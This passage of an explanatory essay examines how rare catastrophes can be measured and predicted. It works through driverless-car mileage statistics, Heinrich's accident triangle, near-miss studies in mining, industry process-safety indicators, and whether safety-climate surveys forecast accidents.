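Driverless cars are an unusually clear example because their record can be compared with that of human drivers, and one fleet has now driven a very long way. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. This is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09, times 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

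This is the minimum. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. To have a good chance of showing that they were 20% safer than people, they would need about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish how safe the cars were before they went on sale. Google's fleet had covered only 1.3 million miles at the time.

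Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports mileages that add up to about 271 million by the end of June 2026, close to the minimum of 275 million. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had about three deaths over that distance. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo's headline comparison combines fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries, so it cannot show whether the fleet has met RAND's condition.

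Even if a record contained no deaths, it would be unclear which version of the car it described. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the RAND calculation dated and points out that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the miles driven before it. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet was covering roughly 4 million miles a week that spring. If only the miles since the latest update counted, a week without a death would show no more than that the death rate was below about 75 per 100 million miles, roughly seventy times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier miles is too strict, since most updates presumably leave most of the driving unchanged. But engineers have to judge how much of the old record still applies, because it can't be calculated from the Poisson model.

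The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it varies with the road and the vehicle. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, so a national average for every kind of road and vehicle is a poor match. Waymo instead compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates, and Quartz reports that the research has been peer-reviewed.

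The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. If the human benchmark is correct, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, allowing for the small number of Waymo crashes.

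Hopkins advises counting a more frequent precursor when the worst outcome is too rare to count, and this comparison applies that advice to cars. It supports a claim about deaths only if whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths to a similar degree. That is plausible for ordinary collisions, in which whether someone is hurt or killed depends on speed and luck. It is less plausible for a rare software fault that could kill several people at once without having caused a smaller crash first.

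## Do minor accidents and near misses predict disasters?

Safety managers have long used the number of minor accidents to judge the risk of serious ones. The best-known source of this practice is Herbert Heinrich, who studied an insurance company's accident records. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. He drew these numbers as a triangle, and Rebbitt (2014) writes in *Pyramid Power* that no image is more firmly imprinted on the safety profession.

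People have read three claims into the triangle. The ratio claim is that major accidents, minor accidents and near misses occur in a stable proportion. The shared-cause claim is that all three have the same causes. The reduction claim is that a company can prevent major accidents by having fewer minor ones.

A stable ratio does not establish either of the other two claims. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips and cuts and 10 gas leaks a year, and one leak in a thousand causes an explosion. If these rates stay constant, the ratio of minor events to explosions will be stable in the long run. If the managers halve the slips and cuts, the number of minor events falls from 310 to 160, but an explosion is as likely as before.

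### Is there a stable ratio?

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his data are not available and his definitions of major and minor injuries are unclear. Frank Bird later analysed 1,753,498 accidents from 21 groups of industries. According to Hollnagel (2015), Bird found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each major injury, and thought it foolish to direct all safety work at the few serious events. Hollnagel lists the idea that different types of accident occur in characteristic ratios among the myths of safety.

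The ratio of non-injury accidents to reportable injuries varies between industries. Rebbitt reproduces British figures of 48 non-injury accidents per reportable injury in food manufacture, 126 in oil production and 3,569 in construction. Some of that difference probably comes from what people chose to count.

Within one country, the ratio can be much steadier. *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) analysed 23,030 accidents that caused death, permanent injury or hospital admission. Its yearly totals give between 23 and 31 victims for every death, and with 60 to 95 deaths a year, chance alone could produce that much variation. Both deaths and victims declined over the twelve years.

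But not every hazard declined, and a manager who saw only the national ratio would have missed the differences between them. Bellamy and colleagues sorted the accidents into 36 types, and nine of these accounted for almost all of the reduction in victims (47 of 49 a year). Falls from ladders, blows from falling objects and collisions with moving vehicles made up over a fifth of the accidents and did not decline. The number of people trapped by machines or between objects rose.

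### Do small and large accidents share causes?

The safety researcher Andrew Hale thinks people misread the triangle. In *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents* (2002), he traces the claim that minor and major accidents share causes to "careless reasoning" and says that the limited research available does not support it. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle*, a trade magazine summary of his own paper, explains why the claim seems so obvious. An object that falls from a crane may kill the person below, graze them or miss. The cause is the same in each case and the outcome depends on luck, so it makes sense to learn from the misses.

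The crane example does not generalise to every accident on a site. Dunlop describes research on chemical plants which found that most injuries leading to lost working time came from activities such as walking around the site, or from vehicle collisions. Hale says that encouraging people to hold the handrail on the stairs will do little to prevent chemical disasters. He does not deny that minor accidents can sometimes predict major ones, but he wants companies to identify the sequences of events that could end in disaster and concentrate on those.

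Heinrich was partly responsible for the misreading of his triangle. His ratio concerned similar accidents, which fits the crane example. But Rebbitt reports that Heinrich also wrote that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes, and that repeated accidents without injury inevitably lead to a major one.

If Hale is right, small accidents should be informative about large ones when both involve the same hazard. Linda Bellamy tested this in a 2015 study of about 23,000 serious Dutch accidents, *Exploring the relationship between major hazard, fatal and non-fatal accidents through outcomes and causes*. According to Yorio and colleagues, she concluded that frequent, less severe accidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. This counts against the general shared-cause claim. It also counts against the view that worker injuries are never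 informative about major accidents, since a leak that burns one worker may have the same causes as one that destroys a plant.

*The use of the STORYBUILDER database* (Bellamy, 2018) describes 330 Dutch chemical accidents involving a loss of containment, about 10% of which were reportable to the European Union's database of major accidents. In nearly half of the cases with a full analysis, staff failed to correct a problem because nothing properly indicated it to them. The same thing happened at Texas City, where the gauge showed a falling level while the tower filled. An auditor who found several small releases with this cause would have good reason to check the instruments on the larger vessels.

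Bellamy compared the causes of past accidents but didn't test whether one year's small accidents forecast the next year's large ones. Even her "less severe" accidents were bad enough to put someone in hospital. Bellamy and colleagues estimate that such accidents make up only about 1% of all Dutch accidents at work, so the results may not extend to near misses.

A falling injury count can mislead even within one hazard. The number of people hurt by releases from closed containers fell in the Netherlands, and Bellamy and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fewer failures of personal protective equipment. Gloves and masks protect workers but don't keep the chemical in its container, so injuries could have fallen without any reduction in the leaks that could cause an explosion. An auditor should therefore track minor accidents that involve the same failed barrier as the potential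 disaster, as well as the same hazard.

### Can minor events forecast deaths?

The most direct test of prediction comes from American mines. Yorio and colleagues asked whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year were related to its chance of a fatal event (one or more deaths) in the next. They also asked whether injuries and near misses were more common in the year after a fatal event.

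| Kind of event | Number, 2006–2017 | Odds of a fatal event next year, for each extra event | Number of events in the year after a fatal event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 13,754 | × 1.03 (1.01–1.05) | × 1.67 (1.25–2.22) |
| Reportable injury, no time lost | 29,534 | × 1.04 (1.01–1.07) | × 1.12 (0.97–1.25) |
| Injury with days lost or restricted duty | 60,735 | × 1.02 (1.01–1.03) | × 1.08 (0.94–1.19) |
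| Permanently disabling injury | 1,010 | × 1.13 (0.83–1.54) | × 1.21 (0.80–1.70) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no relationship. Each extra near miss was associated with a 3% increase in the odds of a fatal event the following year, and each extra injury of the mildest kind with a 4% increase. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For events this rare, the odds almost equal the probability.

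These effects are small. The study's totals and averages imply about 180,000 mine-years (one mine operating for one year), of which roughly 1 in 430 had a fatal event. For a mine with that average risk, one extra near miss raises the next year's risk to about 1 in 420, and ten raise it to about 1 in 320, which still leaves a 99.7% chance that nobody dies there. A regulator with thousands of mines could use such differences to decide which to inspect first, but they would hardly change an auditor's opinion of a single mine.

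The result for disabling injuries does not rule out an effect. The best estimate is the largest of the four, a 13% increase in the odds, but there were so few of these injuries that the true figure could be anything from a 17% decrease to a 54% increase. In an earlier study of an overlapping set of mines, Yorio and Moore (2018) found a significant effect for disabling injuries and none for the two milder kinds. Only near misses predicted deaths in both studies.

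All of these estimates adjust for hours worked, because a mine with 500 workers will tend to have more near misses and more deaths than one with five, even if workers at both are equally safe. Hours worked was the strongest predictor of a fatal event in every model.

But hours do not capture the type of mine, and the models have no term for it. Nearly half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, and 18% were coal mines. The events that mines must report by law include roof falls, ignitions of gas or dust, and hoist failures. An underground coal mine can have all of these, while a gravel pit has few of them, and the coal mine also has more hazards that can kill people. Some of the 3% may therefore just reflect the difference between coal mines and gravel pits, which an auditor would know without counting these events. The results also do not show that a particular mine becomes more dangerous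 when its near misses rise, because they mix comparisons between mines with changes at the same mine.

The larger problem for an auditor of rare disasters is that the models mostly describe single deaths. Of the 413 fatal events, 392 killed one person. The other 21 killed 77 people in total, including 29 at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2010 and nine at Crandall Canyon in 2007. Yorio and colleagues counted each of these as one fatal event, the same as a single death, which kept a few disasters from dominating the results. The models could work well for single deaths and still fail to give any warning of an explosion, and twelve years of national records contain too few disasters to test this.

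Results from other industries are mixed. Helene Thorsen compared injury rates with fatality rates at some of the world's largest oil and gas companies for 2008 to 2011. *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities* (Thorsen and Njå, 2014) reports that she found no correlation and concludes that injury rates do not predict major accident risk. The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because a company's fatality rate includes deaths from falls and other ordinary accidents, which makes it a poor measure of major accident risk. With only four years of deaths at a limited number of companies, the comparison could also easily miss a moderate relationship.

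Some researchers have even found a negative relationship. Yorio and colleagues cite construction research in which efforts to bring an already low injury count close to zero were associated with more deaths, and commercial aviation research in which more incident reports were associated with fewer deaths. One explanation is that pressure to show good numbers discourages people from reporting risks. If so, a low count may be a bad sign, although other differences between the companies could also explain these results.

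### Does cutting minor accidents prevent major ones?

None of these studies tests the reduction claim directly. A direct test would need enough sites to compare later deaths at those that reduced their minor accidents with deaths at similar sites that did not. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls it a myth that fewer accidents mean an equivalent drop in severe injuries. Rebbitt notes that American injury rates have fallen much faster than fatality rates since the 1990s. This seems to support Manuele, but Rebbitt adds that many people blame the gap on poor reporting of injuries. Paul Difford, a critic of Manuele, replied that no evidence shows Heinrich was wrong, but he also doubts that reducing minor injuries would reduce major ones in proportion.

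The claim is plausible where the minor and major accidents share a barrier, as with the crane, where securing the loads properly will prevent both the near misses and the deaths. It is much less plausible for slips and explosions. Yorio and colleagues point out that work on minor accidents could increase the danger if it takes effort away from the hazards that kill. They also note that frequent small events give an organisation useful practice in investigating and fixing problems. Hale advises preventing minor injuries because they are painful and costly, without expecting this to control the major hazards.

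### More danger or better reporting?

Near misses are also hard to count, because most become known only if someone reports them. Forty reports could mean that a site had 50 near misses and people reported 80% of them, or that it had 200 and people reported 20%, in which case the site is far more dangerous.

In the mining records, mines reported 1.67 times as many near misses in the year after a fatal event as expected for their hours of work, but none of the three kinds of injury was significantly more common. If the mines had become that much more dangerous, injuries should probably have risen too. Yorio and colleagues infer that workers become more willing to report near misses after a death. This is reasonable, but the higher count could again reflect the type of mine, since coal mines may have more near misses than gravel pits both before and after a death.

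So either a rise or a fall in the count may be good or bad news. Thorsen and Njå say that an indicator should not allow an organisation to look better by changing its reporting routines, but a raw count of near misses allows this.

To tell whether a rise in near-miss reports reflects better reporting or more danger, an auditor can compare the reports with events that are harder to hide, such as injuries that need hospital treatment or damage that needs expensive repairs. If reports double while these events stay level, better reporting is the likelier explanation. If both go up, the site has probably become more dangerous. Rebbitt recommends tracking the ratio of near-miss and hazard reports to injuries and property damage at each site to see how well reporting works there. Because ratios vary so much between industries, auditors should compare a site's ratio with its own past or with similar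 sites.

The auditor can also look at which near misses account for the increase. According to Dunlop, Hale expects people to report an event more readily when it could easily have caused a major injury. A reporting campaign should therefore add mostly trivial cases, since people were already more likely to report the dangerous ones. A rise in the most dangerous cases, such as large gas leaks, is harder to attribute to better reporting.

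The best check on near-miss reports is a record that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose the maintenance log shows 40 relief valves that stuck during the year, the near-miss reports include 30, and 20 appear in both. The reports then cover half of the cases in the log. If they also cover half of the cases missing from the log, about 60 valves stuck in all. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the two records are independent, and the estimate will be too low if the most conspicuous failures tend to appear in both.

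At Texas City, the control computer had recorded the tower's repeated overfilling, but operators never reported it. A count of near-miss reports would therefore have missed the events that led to the explosion. An auditor could have discovered the omission by comparing the reports with the computer's record.

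## How do high-hazard industries build indicators for catastrophes?

Small accidents can be warning signs of a disaster if they involve the same hazard and, ideally, the same failed barrier. So someone has to decide which hazards and barriers matter before measuring anything. Regulators, trade bodies and researchers have developed several procedures for this.

### Starting from a disaster scenario

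In its guide for chemical plants, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises a company to start by writing down how a major accident could happen at its site, then list the controls meant to prevent it and agree what each control should achieve. For each control, the company then chooses one measure that shows when the control has failed and one or two that show whether staff are keeping it in working order.

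The guide's worked example is a storage site with 160 large tanks, filled mostly from ships. One scenario is that a tank overflows during filling. This could happen because of poor communication, because someone sends the liquid to the wrong tank, or because a gauge fails. HSE lists four controls against overfilling and selects these measures for them (in shortened form):

| Control | Measure of failure | Measures of upkeep |
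|---|---|---|
| Instruments and alarms | Number that fail in use or in tests | Share of tests done on schedule; share of repairs done on schedule |
| Staff competence | Transfers that go wrong because staff lack knowledge or experience | Share of transfer staff with the required competence |
| Operating procedures | Transfers that go wrong because instructions are wrong or unclear | Share of procedures reviewed on time |
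| Communication | Transfers that go wrong because communication breaks down | Share of transfers authorised before they start; share followed by checks that pumps are off and valves closed |

HSE considered other indicators but kept the list short because busy managers lose interest in a long one. It rejected a count of tanks that overfilled because of a faulty gauge or alarm, since the count of faulty instruments already includes these cases and gives the site more events to work with.

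Each measure of upkeep needs a tolerance, the point at which a poor result goes to senior managers. For example, a company might accept 5% of alarm tests being late. HSE wants the management team to set this level, not the person responsible for the tests. It suggests summarising the results of several plants with a traffic-light system in which one red plant can turn the whole site red. This would avoid the problem at BP, where combined reports hid individual refineries' results.

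HSE also explains how to read the two kinds of measure together. If staff test the alarms on schedule but the alarms keep failing, the control is probably ineffective. If upkeep is poor but there are few failures, the company's measure of upkeep is probably too far removed from the control.

The second inference is risky. An alarm that nobody tests cannot fail a test, so the failure count may be low because testing was delayed. Neglect can also take years to cause a visible failure. Before dropping a measure of upkeep for this reason, an auditor should check how many tests staff ran and how long the neglect has lasted.

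### Counting releases across an industry

Because each site chooses its own measures under the UK method, an auditor cannot easily compare two sites. After Texas City, American investigators called for common indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published *Recommended Practice 754*, a standard with four tiers. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) uses the same tiers for the chemical industry.

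Tier 1 covers the most serious losses of containment, and Tier 2 covers less serious ones. The criteria include injuries, the cost of a fire or explosion, official evacuations and the amount of material released within an hour. Tier 3 covers near misses, and the repeated overfilling of the Texas City tower would belong there. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management systems. API's examples include completing emergency drills, managing fatigue and reviewing the safety of changes to the plant. According to CCPS, no definite line separates Tiers 3 and 4.

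Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 to API for its national figures. They use Tiers 3 and 4 internally, and each site defines its own measures for them. In 2025, API received reports from 92 refineries, which had a total of 77 Tier 1 events and 182 Tier 2 events. That is an average of 0.84 Tier 1 events per refinery, or about five every six years.

A single refinery has too few Tier 1 events in a year to use them as a rate. Under the Poisson model, an average refinery has a 43% chance of no Tier 1 events in a year, a 36% chance of one and a 20% chance of two or more, even if its safety doesn't change. Five years of data help only a little. An average refinery would have nine or more events in five years less than 3% of the time, so nine would be a reasonable alarm level. But a refinery with twice the average risk would reach that level only 46% of the time.

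Adding Tier 2 raises the average to 2.8 events a year, which is still too few for an indicator at one site. A refinery that follows Hopkins's advice to use more frequent events therefore has to rely on Tiers 3 and 4. Unlike its figures for Tiers 1 and 2, its figures for these tiers can't be compared with anyone else's.

The counts are more useful for the industry as a whole, although API warns against reading much into a single year and publishes five-year averages. Tier 1 events fell from 90 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Allowing for hours worked, chance would produce a fall at least this large about one time in five. Tier 2 events fell from 234 to 182, which chance would produce only about one time in a hundred. But Tier 2 events also fell from 264 to 182 in 2020, then rose to 219 the next year.

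The five-year average rate of Tier 1 events has fallen by a third since 2012, but all the decline had happened by 2020. In 2021 the third edition of the standard moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and removed outdoor releases of moderate acids and bases from Tier 2. CCPS notes that this may lower the counts without reducing the amounts released. The Tier 1 average has not fallen since, although the narrower definition should have pushed it down slightly. API (2026) published a fourth edition in August that adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation, so the counts may shift again without any change in the refineries.

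### Monitoring the assumptions behind a design

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, doubts that an industry-wide list of indicators can work well. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), which BP partly funded, she argues that most major accidents follow a gradual drift into danger, as an organisation relaxes its safeguards under pressure from other goals. That drift looks different at each plant, depending on how the plant is supposed to stay safe. She points out that decades of effort to find general indicators have made little progress, and suggests that effective ones may not exist. NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month before the loss of Columbia, and she says none of them helped to predict it.

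The lack of progress is weak evidence for her conclusion, because disasters are so rare that even a good general indicator would be hard to recognise. Her point about drift is more persuasive, because the same figure can mean different things at different plants. A maintenance backlog of 1,000 hours might be painting at one refinery and work on relief valves at another.

Leveson also criticises guides that start from a hazard analysis, as most of the industry's standards do. She says they treat an accident as a chain of component failures and so miss less direct causes, such as management decisions. Most also use estimates of likelihood to narrow the search, and these can be badly wrong. In one of her examples, Boeing's 787 had two battery incidents in its first 52,000 flight hours, although the assumed rate was one per 10 million hours. At that rate, the chance of two or more incidents so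 soon would be about 1 in 74,000.

Her alternative is to write down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends, including assumptions about operators and managers, and to monitor each for signs that it is weakening. Suppose the designers of a storage tank assumed that an operator would have 20 minutes to react between the high-level alarm and an overflow. The company later installs a larger pump, which cuts this to 10 minutes and makes the tank more dangerous, even though every alarm still passes its test.

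Leveson distinguishes several responses to an assumption like this:

- A shaping action helps to keep it true, such as a device that limits the flow into the tank.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as an independent switch that stops the pump.
- A signpost is a foreseeable change that should trigger a review, such as a plan to replace the pump.
- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned, for example by timing how fast the tank fills in practice.

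The 1984 toxic gas release at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, shows why the assumptions matter. The operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool. According to Leveson, the plant turned the unit off, probably to save money, and raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold to match. The alarm could have passed a test at its new setting and still given no early warning.

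An assumption may also be disproved without the right people finding out. The Space Shuttle's designers relied on two O-ring seals that were supposed to fail independently. Tests disproved this years before Challenger was lost, but nobody updated the database at the centre where managers made the launch decision.

To decide which assumptions to monitor, Leveson asks only whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. This guards against false precision, but it may produce a very long list. Someone must still choose which assumptions to check most often, which seems hard to do without judging which are most likely to fail. Leveson accepts that plausibility is in a sense a proxy for likelihood, but thinks a yes-or-no judgement leaves less room for error.

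### Weighting precursors by how many people they could kill

Norway's regulator, now called Havtil, measures risk across the country's whole offshore oil and gas industry. Its Risk Level project began in 2000 and produced its first results in 2001 (Vinnem, 2025, *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*). Havtil collects reports of 21 defined types of hazard and accident, including gas leaks, loss of well control, and ships on a collision course with a platform (Havtil, 2026).

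Havtil gives each precursor that could become a major accident a weight reflecting how many people it could kill if it did. The weights are fixed for each type of incident and facility, but Havtil assesses especially serious incidents individually. It adds up the weights, divides the total by the hours worked offshore and scales the result so that 2005 equals 100. A gas leak's contribution to risk is roughly proportional to its rate, so a leak of 1 kilogram a second counts about ten times as much as a leak of 0.1 kilograms a second.

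In 2025 there were 32 of these precursors on offshore facilities (the index leaves out helicopters), down from a peak of 120 in 2002. They included 15 well control incidents, five gas leaks and six cases of damage to structures or marine systems. The weighted index was slightly lower than in 2024 and has fallen over the long term, though it has levelled off in recent years.

Weighting incidents by severity makes sense because a plain count would give a minor leak and a near-blowout equal importance, but it also makes the index noisier. Suppose 31 incidents have a weight of 1 and one serious incident has a weight of 20 (invented figures). The total is 51, and without the serious incident it would be 31, or 39% lower. In percentage terms, such an index would fluctuate about as much as a plain count of six events a year. Havtil acknowledges the problem, relies on three-year averages, and says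 that yearly values deserve less attention as incidents become rarer.

The index also depends on the assumption that the precursors are related to the disasters. For damage to structures, Havtil acknowledges that it has to assume minor incidents are connected to the worst accidents, because those accidents are too rare to show a trend.

Companies also send Havtil the results of routine tests on their barriers. For each type of barrier, the industry has a norm for the share of tests that may fail, such as 1% for fire detectors. In 2025 three facilities exceeded that norm. The average failure rate across all facilities exceeded the norm for several types of valve, including those that open to release gas pressure in an emergency and those that open to spray water on a fire. The regulator can use these failure rates to compare facilities that have had no accidents, which it could not easily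 do with the UK method or the American tiers.

The comparison depends on which average is used. If one platform has 2 failures in 10 tests and another has 10 in 1,000, the mean of their failure rates is 10.5%, but only 1.2% of all the tests failed. Havtil publishes both types of average. The first weights every platform equally, so it is better at revealing a bad platform that does few tests.

Norway's other figures for 2025 conflict with the falling index. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in a year, and several platforms fell behind on safety-critical maintenance. In Havtil's survey, more than 40% of workers thought inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe, though this was a slight improvement on 2023. By HSE's rule of thumb, the backlog might be the wrong thing to measure, but it is at least as plausible that one year of extra backlog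 has not yet had time to cause leaks.

### Checking the controls while people work

Matthew Hallowell, who led the study of injury rates discussed earlier, helped develop a measure that does not require any accident or near miss, described in *Moving Beyond TRIR* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023). Observers visit a job in progress and list the hazards with enough energy to kill or seriously injure someone. The usual threshold is about 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an adult falling two metres. The observers then check whether each hazard has a direct control, which targets the hazard and still works if a worker makes a mistake. A guard rail qualifies, but a warning sign or training does not.

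The score is the share of these hazards that have a direct control. If observers find 100 hazards and 80 have a direct control, the score is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. A busy site could collect 100 observations quickly, whereas an average refinery would need over a century to have 100 Tier 1 events. The interval assumes that observers see a fair sample of the work, which they will not if supervisors know when to expect them.

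The method mainly measures personal safety. An observer at Texas City would have had no reason to check the liquid level inside a closed tower.

### What happens when nobody listed the path?

| Design | What people must know in advance | Can sites be compared? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's scenarios | How a disaster could happen and which controls prevent it | Not easily, since each site chooses its measures | Scenarios that nobody listed |
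| API's tiers | Which releases are serious enough to count | Yes for Tiers 1 and 2, but only over many years | Disasters without a smaller release first |
| Leveson's assumptions | What the safety of the design depends on | No, since the assumptions are specific to each system | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| Havtil's index | Which precursors could kill, and how many people | Yes for barrier tests; the index suits the whole industry | Events outside the defined types |
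| High-energy control assessments | Which hazards can kill, and what counts as a direct control | Yes, if observers use the same rules and the work is similar | Hazards that observers cannot see |

Texas City is a good test of these designs because the refinery's own hazard studies had missed the danger of an overfilled tower. A team using the UK method would have started from the same studies, so it probably would not have chosen an indicator for overfilling. The team might still have discovered the faulty instruments through a general measure of alarm failures, if staff tested the alarms.

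API's upper tiers have an advantage here because they classify a release by its consequences, regardless of cause. Earlier releases from the stack would have counted if they were large enough, even though nobody had foreseen how the tower would overflow. But the count would not have shown where the problem was, and a disaster can occur without a smaller release first.

Leveson's method could have given an earlier warning. One assumption at Texas City was that the liquid would stay within the short range of the tower's gauge during a start-up. An engineer could have written this down without imagining how liquid might reach the stack. The computer's records would then have shown that the assumption failed in most start-ups. This is easy to say in hindsight, however, and somebody would have had to think of that assumption among hundreds of others.

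A fixed list can leave out even a fatal accident. In February 2024 a rescue helicopter crashed off the Norwegian coast during a training exercise, killing one person. Havtil excludes training flights from its helicopter indicators because their risks differ from those of ordinary flights. That is reasonable, but it means the crash did not affect the indicators.

An auditor can look for gaps in a site's list of indicators, though no procedure can guarantee that the list is complete. She can sample the past year's unusual events from operators' logs, repair records and alarm histories, and check which indicators changed because of each one. If a tower repeatedly filled beyond the range of its gauge and no indicator changed, the site needs a new indicator.

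## Do audit scores and safety surveys predict later accidents?

Even if an auditor's indicators cover the right hazards, they may not predict accidents. An indicator's predictive validity is how well it forecasts the outcome it stands for. The simplest way to test this is to measure the indicator at many sites, then wait and see which sites have accidents.

Researchers have mostly studied this question with surveys of safety climate, which is workers' shared view of how important safety is at their workplace. A survey is cheap, gives every site a score and may reveal problems that workers know about but inspectors don't. The consultants at Texas City recorded workers' fear of a catastrophe shortly before the explosion, but one case can't show how often such fears prove correct.

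### Surveys at chemical plants

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) report a 2007 survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of an international chemical company. The employees rated how far they agreed with twelve statements, such as "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site". The researchers averaged each site's answers and compared the average with the site's releases, fires and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after.

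They measured each relationship with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no relationship, and a negative correlation here means that sites with better answers had fewer incidents. Housekeeping was the best predictor. Its correlation was −0.44 with the next year's minor fires (those causing less than $10,000 of damage) and −0.42 with the more serious releases. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so housekeeping accounted for about 19% of the variation in minor fires.

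But the researchers correlated twelve survey statements with the following year's figures for twelve kinds of incident, and only five of the 144 correlations were statistically significant. If the survey had no predictive value, about seven would have passed the usual 5% test by chance, though the number could easily be higher or lower because the statements overlap. The housekeeping results are stronger than this suggests, because two of them passed a stricter 1% test and an untidy plant may well be badly maintained. They still need confirmation elsewhere.

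The statement closest to auditing was that managers focus on process safety in audits, self-assessments and inspections. Its correlations with the next year's incidents were between −0.04 and 0.07. Payne and colleagues suggest that some statements failed to predict incidents because their scores hardly differed between sites. This does not explain the audit result, because scores on the audit statement varied more between sites than the housekeeping scores did.

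The survey was a worse guide to serious fires and property damage than to less serious ones, though this was not true for releases. Housekeeping had a correlation of only −0.08 with larger fires, but the whole company had about six of these that year, too few to reveal much. All twelve correlations with property damage between $10,000 and $150,000 were slightly positive, so sites with better answers had, if anything, more damage. The researchers left out the company's worst incidents because they were so rare.

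Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, tested how long a survey can predict incidents. They used 7,467 responses from 42 chemical sites, probably from the same survey, and more than 14,000 incidents over four years, counted per employee to allow for site size. Safety climate predicted the more severe incidents for only three months. Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says* quotes Bergman as saying that a survey has "basically no predictive power" from four months onward.

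If that is right, a yearly survey is out of date for three-quarters of the year. But workers' opinion of their site seems unlikely to lose all its relevance so quickly. The researchers tested many periods, and with only 42 sites, a few incidents could change when the relationship stops being significant.

Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, repeated the exercise at an oil and gas company in the Middle East. They surveyed 748 people in 36 departments and classified 940 process-safety events from twelve years of records. Nine of the fourteen survey statements came from the 2010 study, including the one on housekeeping. Departments with better scores had slightly more events afterwards, but the correlations, 0.20 for 2019 and 0.15 for 2020, were not significant. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval for 2019 runs from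 about −0.14 to 0.50, which is consistent with a weak relationship in the expected direction but not with one as strong as −0.4.

The correlations were also positive for all ten earlier years, and significant for three. Payne and colleagues think that managers may have improved safety after the events, which then raised the scores. A simpler explanation is that the departments do different work. In any year, at most 13 of the 36 departments recorded a safety event of any kind. An accounts office, for example, has no leaks and little reason to hold a safety talk before work starts. The significant correlations came largely from survey statements about those talks, so the survey may just have identified the departments that do dangerous work.

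### Leaks offshore

The best result for surveys comes from offshore oil and gas, where studies compared survey scores with hydrocarbon leaks, which can start a major accident. Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet surveyed 2,188 workers on 28 installations for *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011). Installations with worse scores had more leaks over the next twelve months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues later analysed 49,500 responses from eight surveys between 2001 and 2015, and found "some support" for the idea that safety climate predicts leaks and spills.

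However, installations with worse scores had also had more leaks in the twelve months before the survey. Suppose an old platform leaks often every year, and its workers give it a low score because they know this. The score would correctly predict more leaks next year, but so would last year's leak log. To show that the survey improves predictions beyond the leak log, researchers would have to compare installations with the same number of past leaks but different scores.

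If the platform's condition causes both the leaks and the low score, managers will not reduce the leaks by campaigning to improve workers' opinions.

### When accidents lead to audits

The same problem is worse for audits, because managers often order more of them after an accident. Yorio and colleagues describe research by Lingard, Hallowell and colleagues (2017), who followed one infrastructure project for five years. Audit results, observations of workers' behaviour and the number of toolbox talks (short safety meetings) predicted later injury rates. But injury rates also predicted the later number of audits, observations and talks.

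In an invented example, a company audits its 80 ordinary sites twice a year and its 20 dangerous ones every month. An ordinary site has one accident a year. A dangerous site would have five, but the extra audits prevent one, which leaves four. Comparing the sites can mislead, because those audited more often have four times as many accidents per site even though the extra audits prevent accidents.

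Audits can also look more effective than they are. A site that averages two accidents a year will occasionally have six by chance. If the managers respond with extra audits and the site returns to two accidents the next year, the audits will seem to have prevented four, even if they achieved nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Following a single project avoids the differences between sites but doesn't remove this effect.

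The problem affects audit scores less than the number of audits, because a score depends on what the auditors find, not on how worried the managers are. But auditors who have just heard about an accident may look harder and give lower scores. A researcher can avoid much of this by using only routine audits that the company scheduled in advance.

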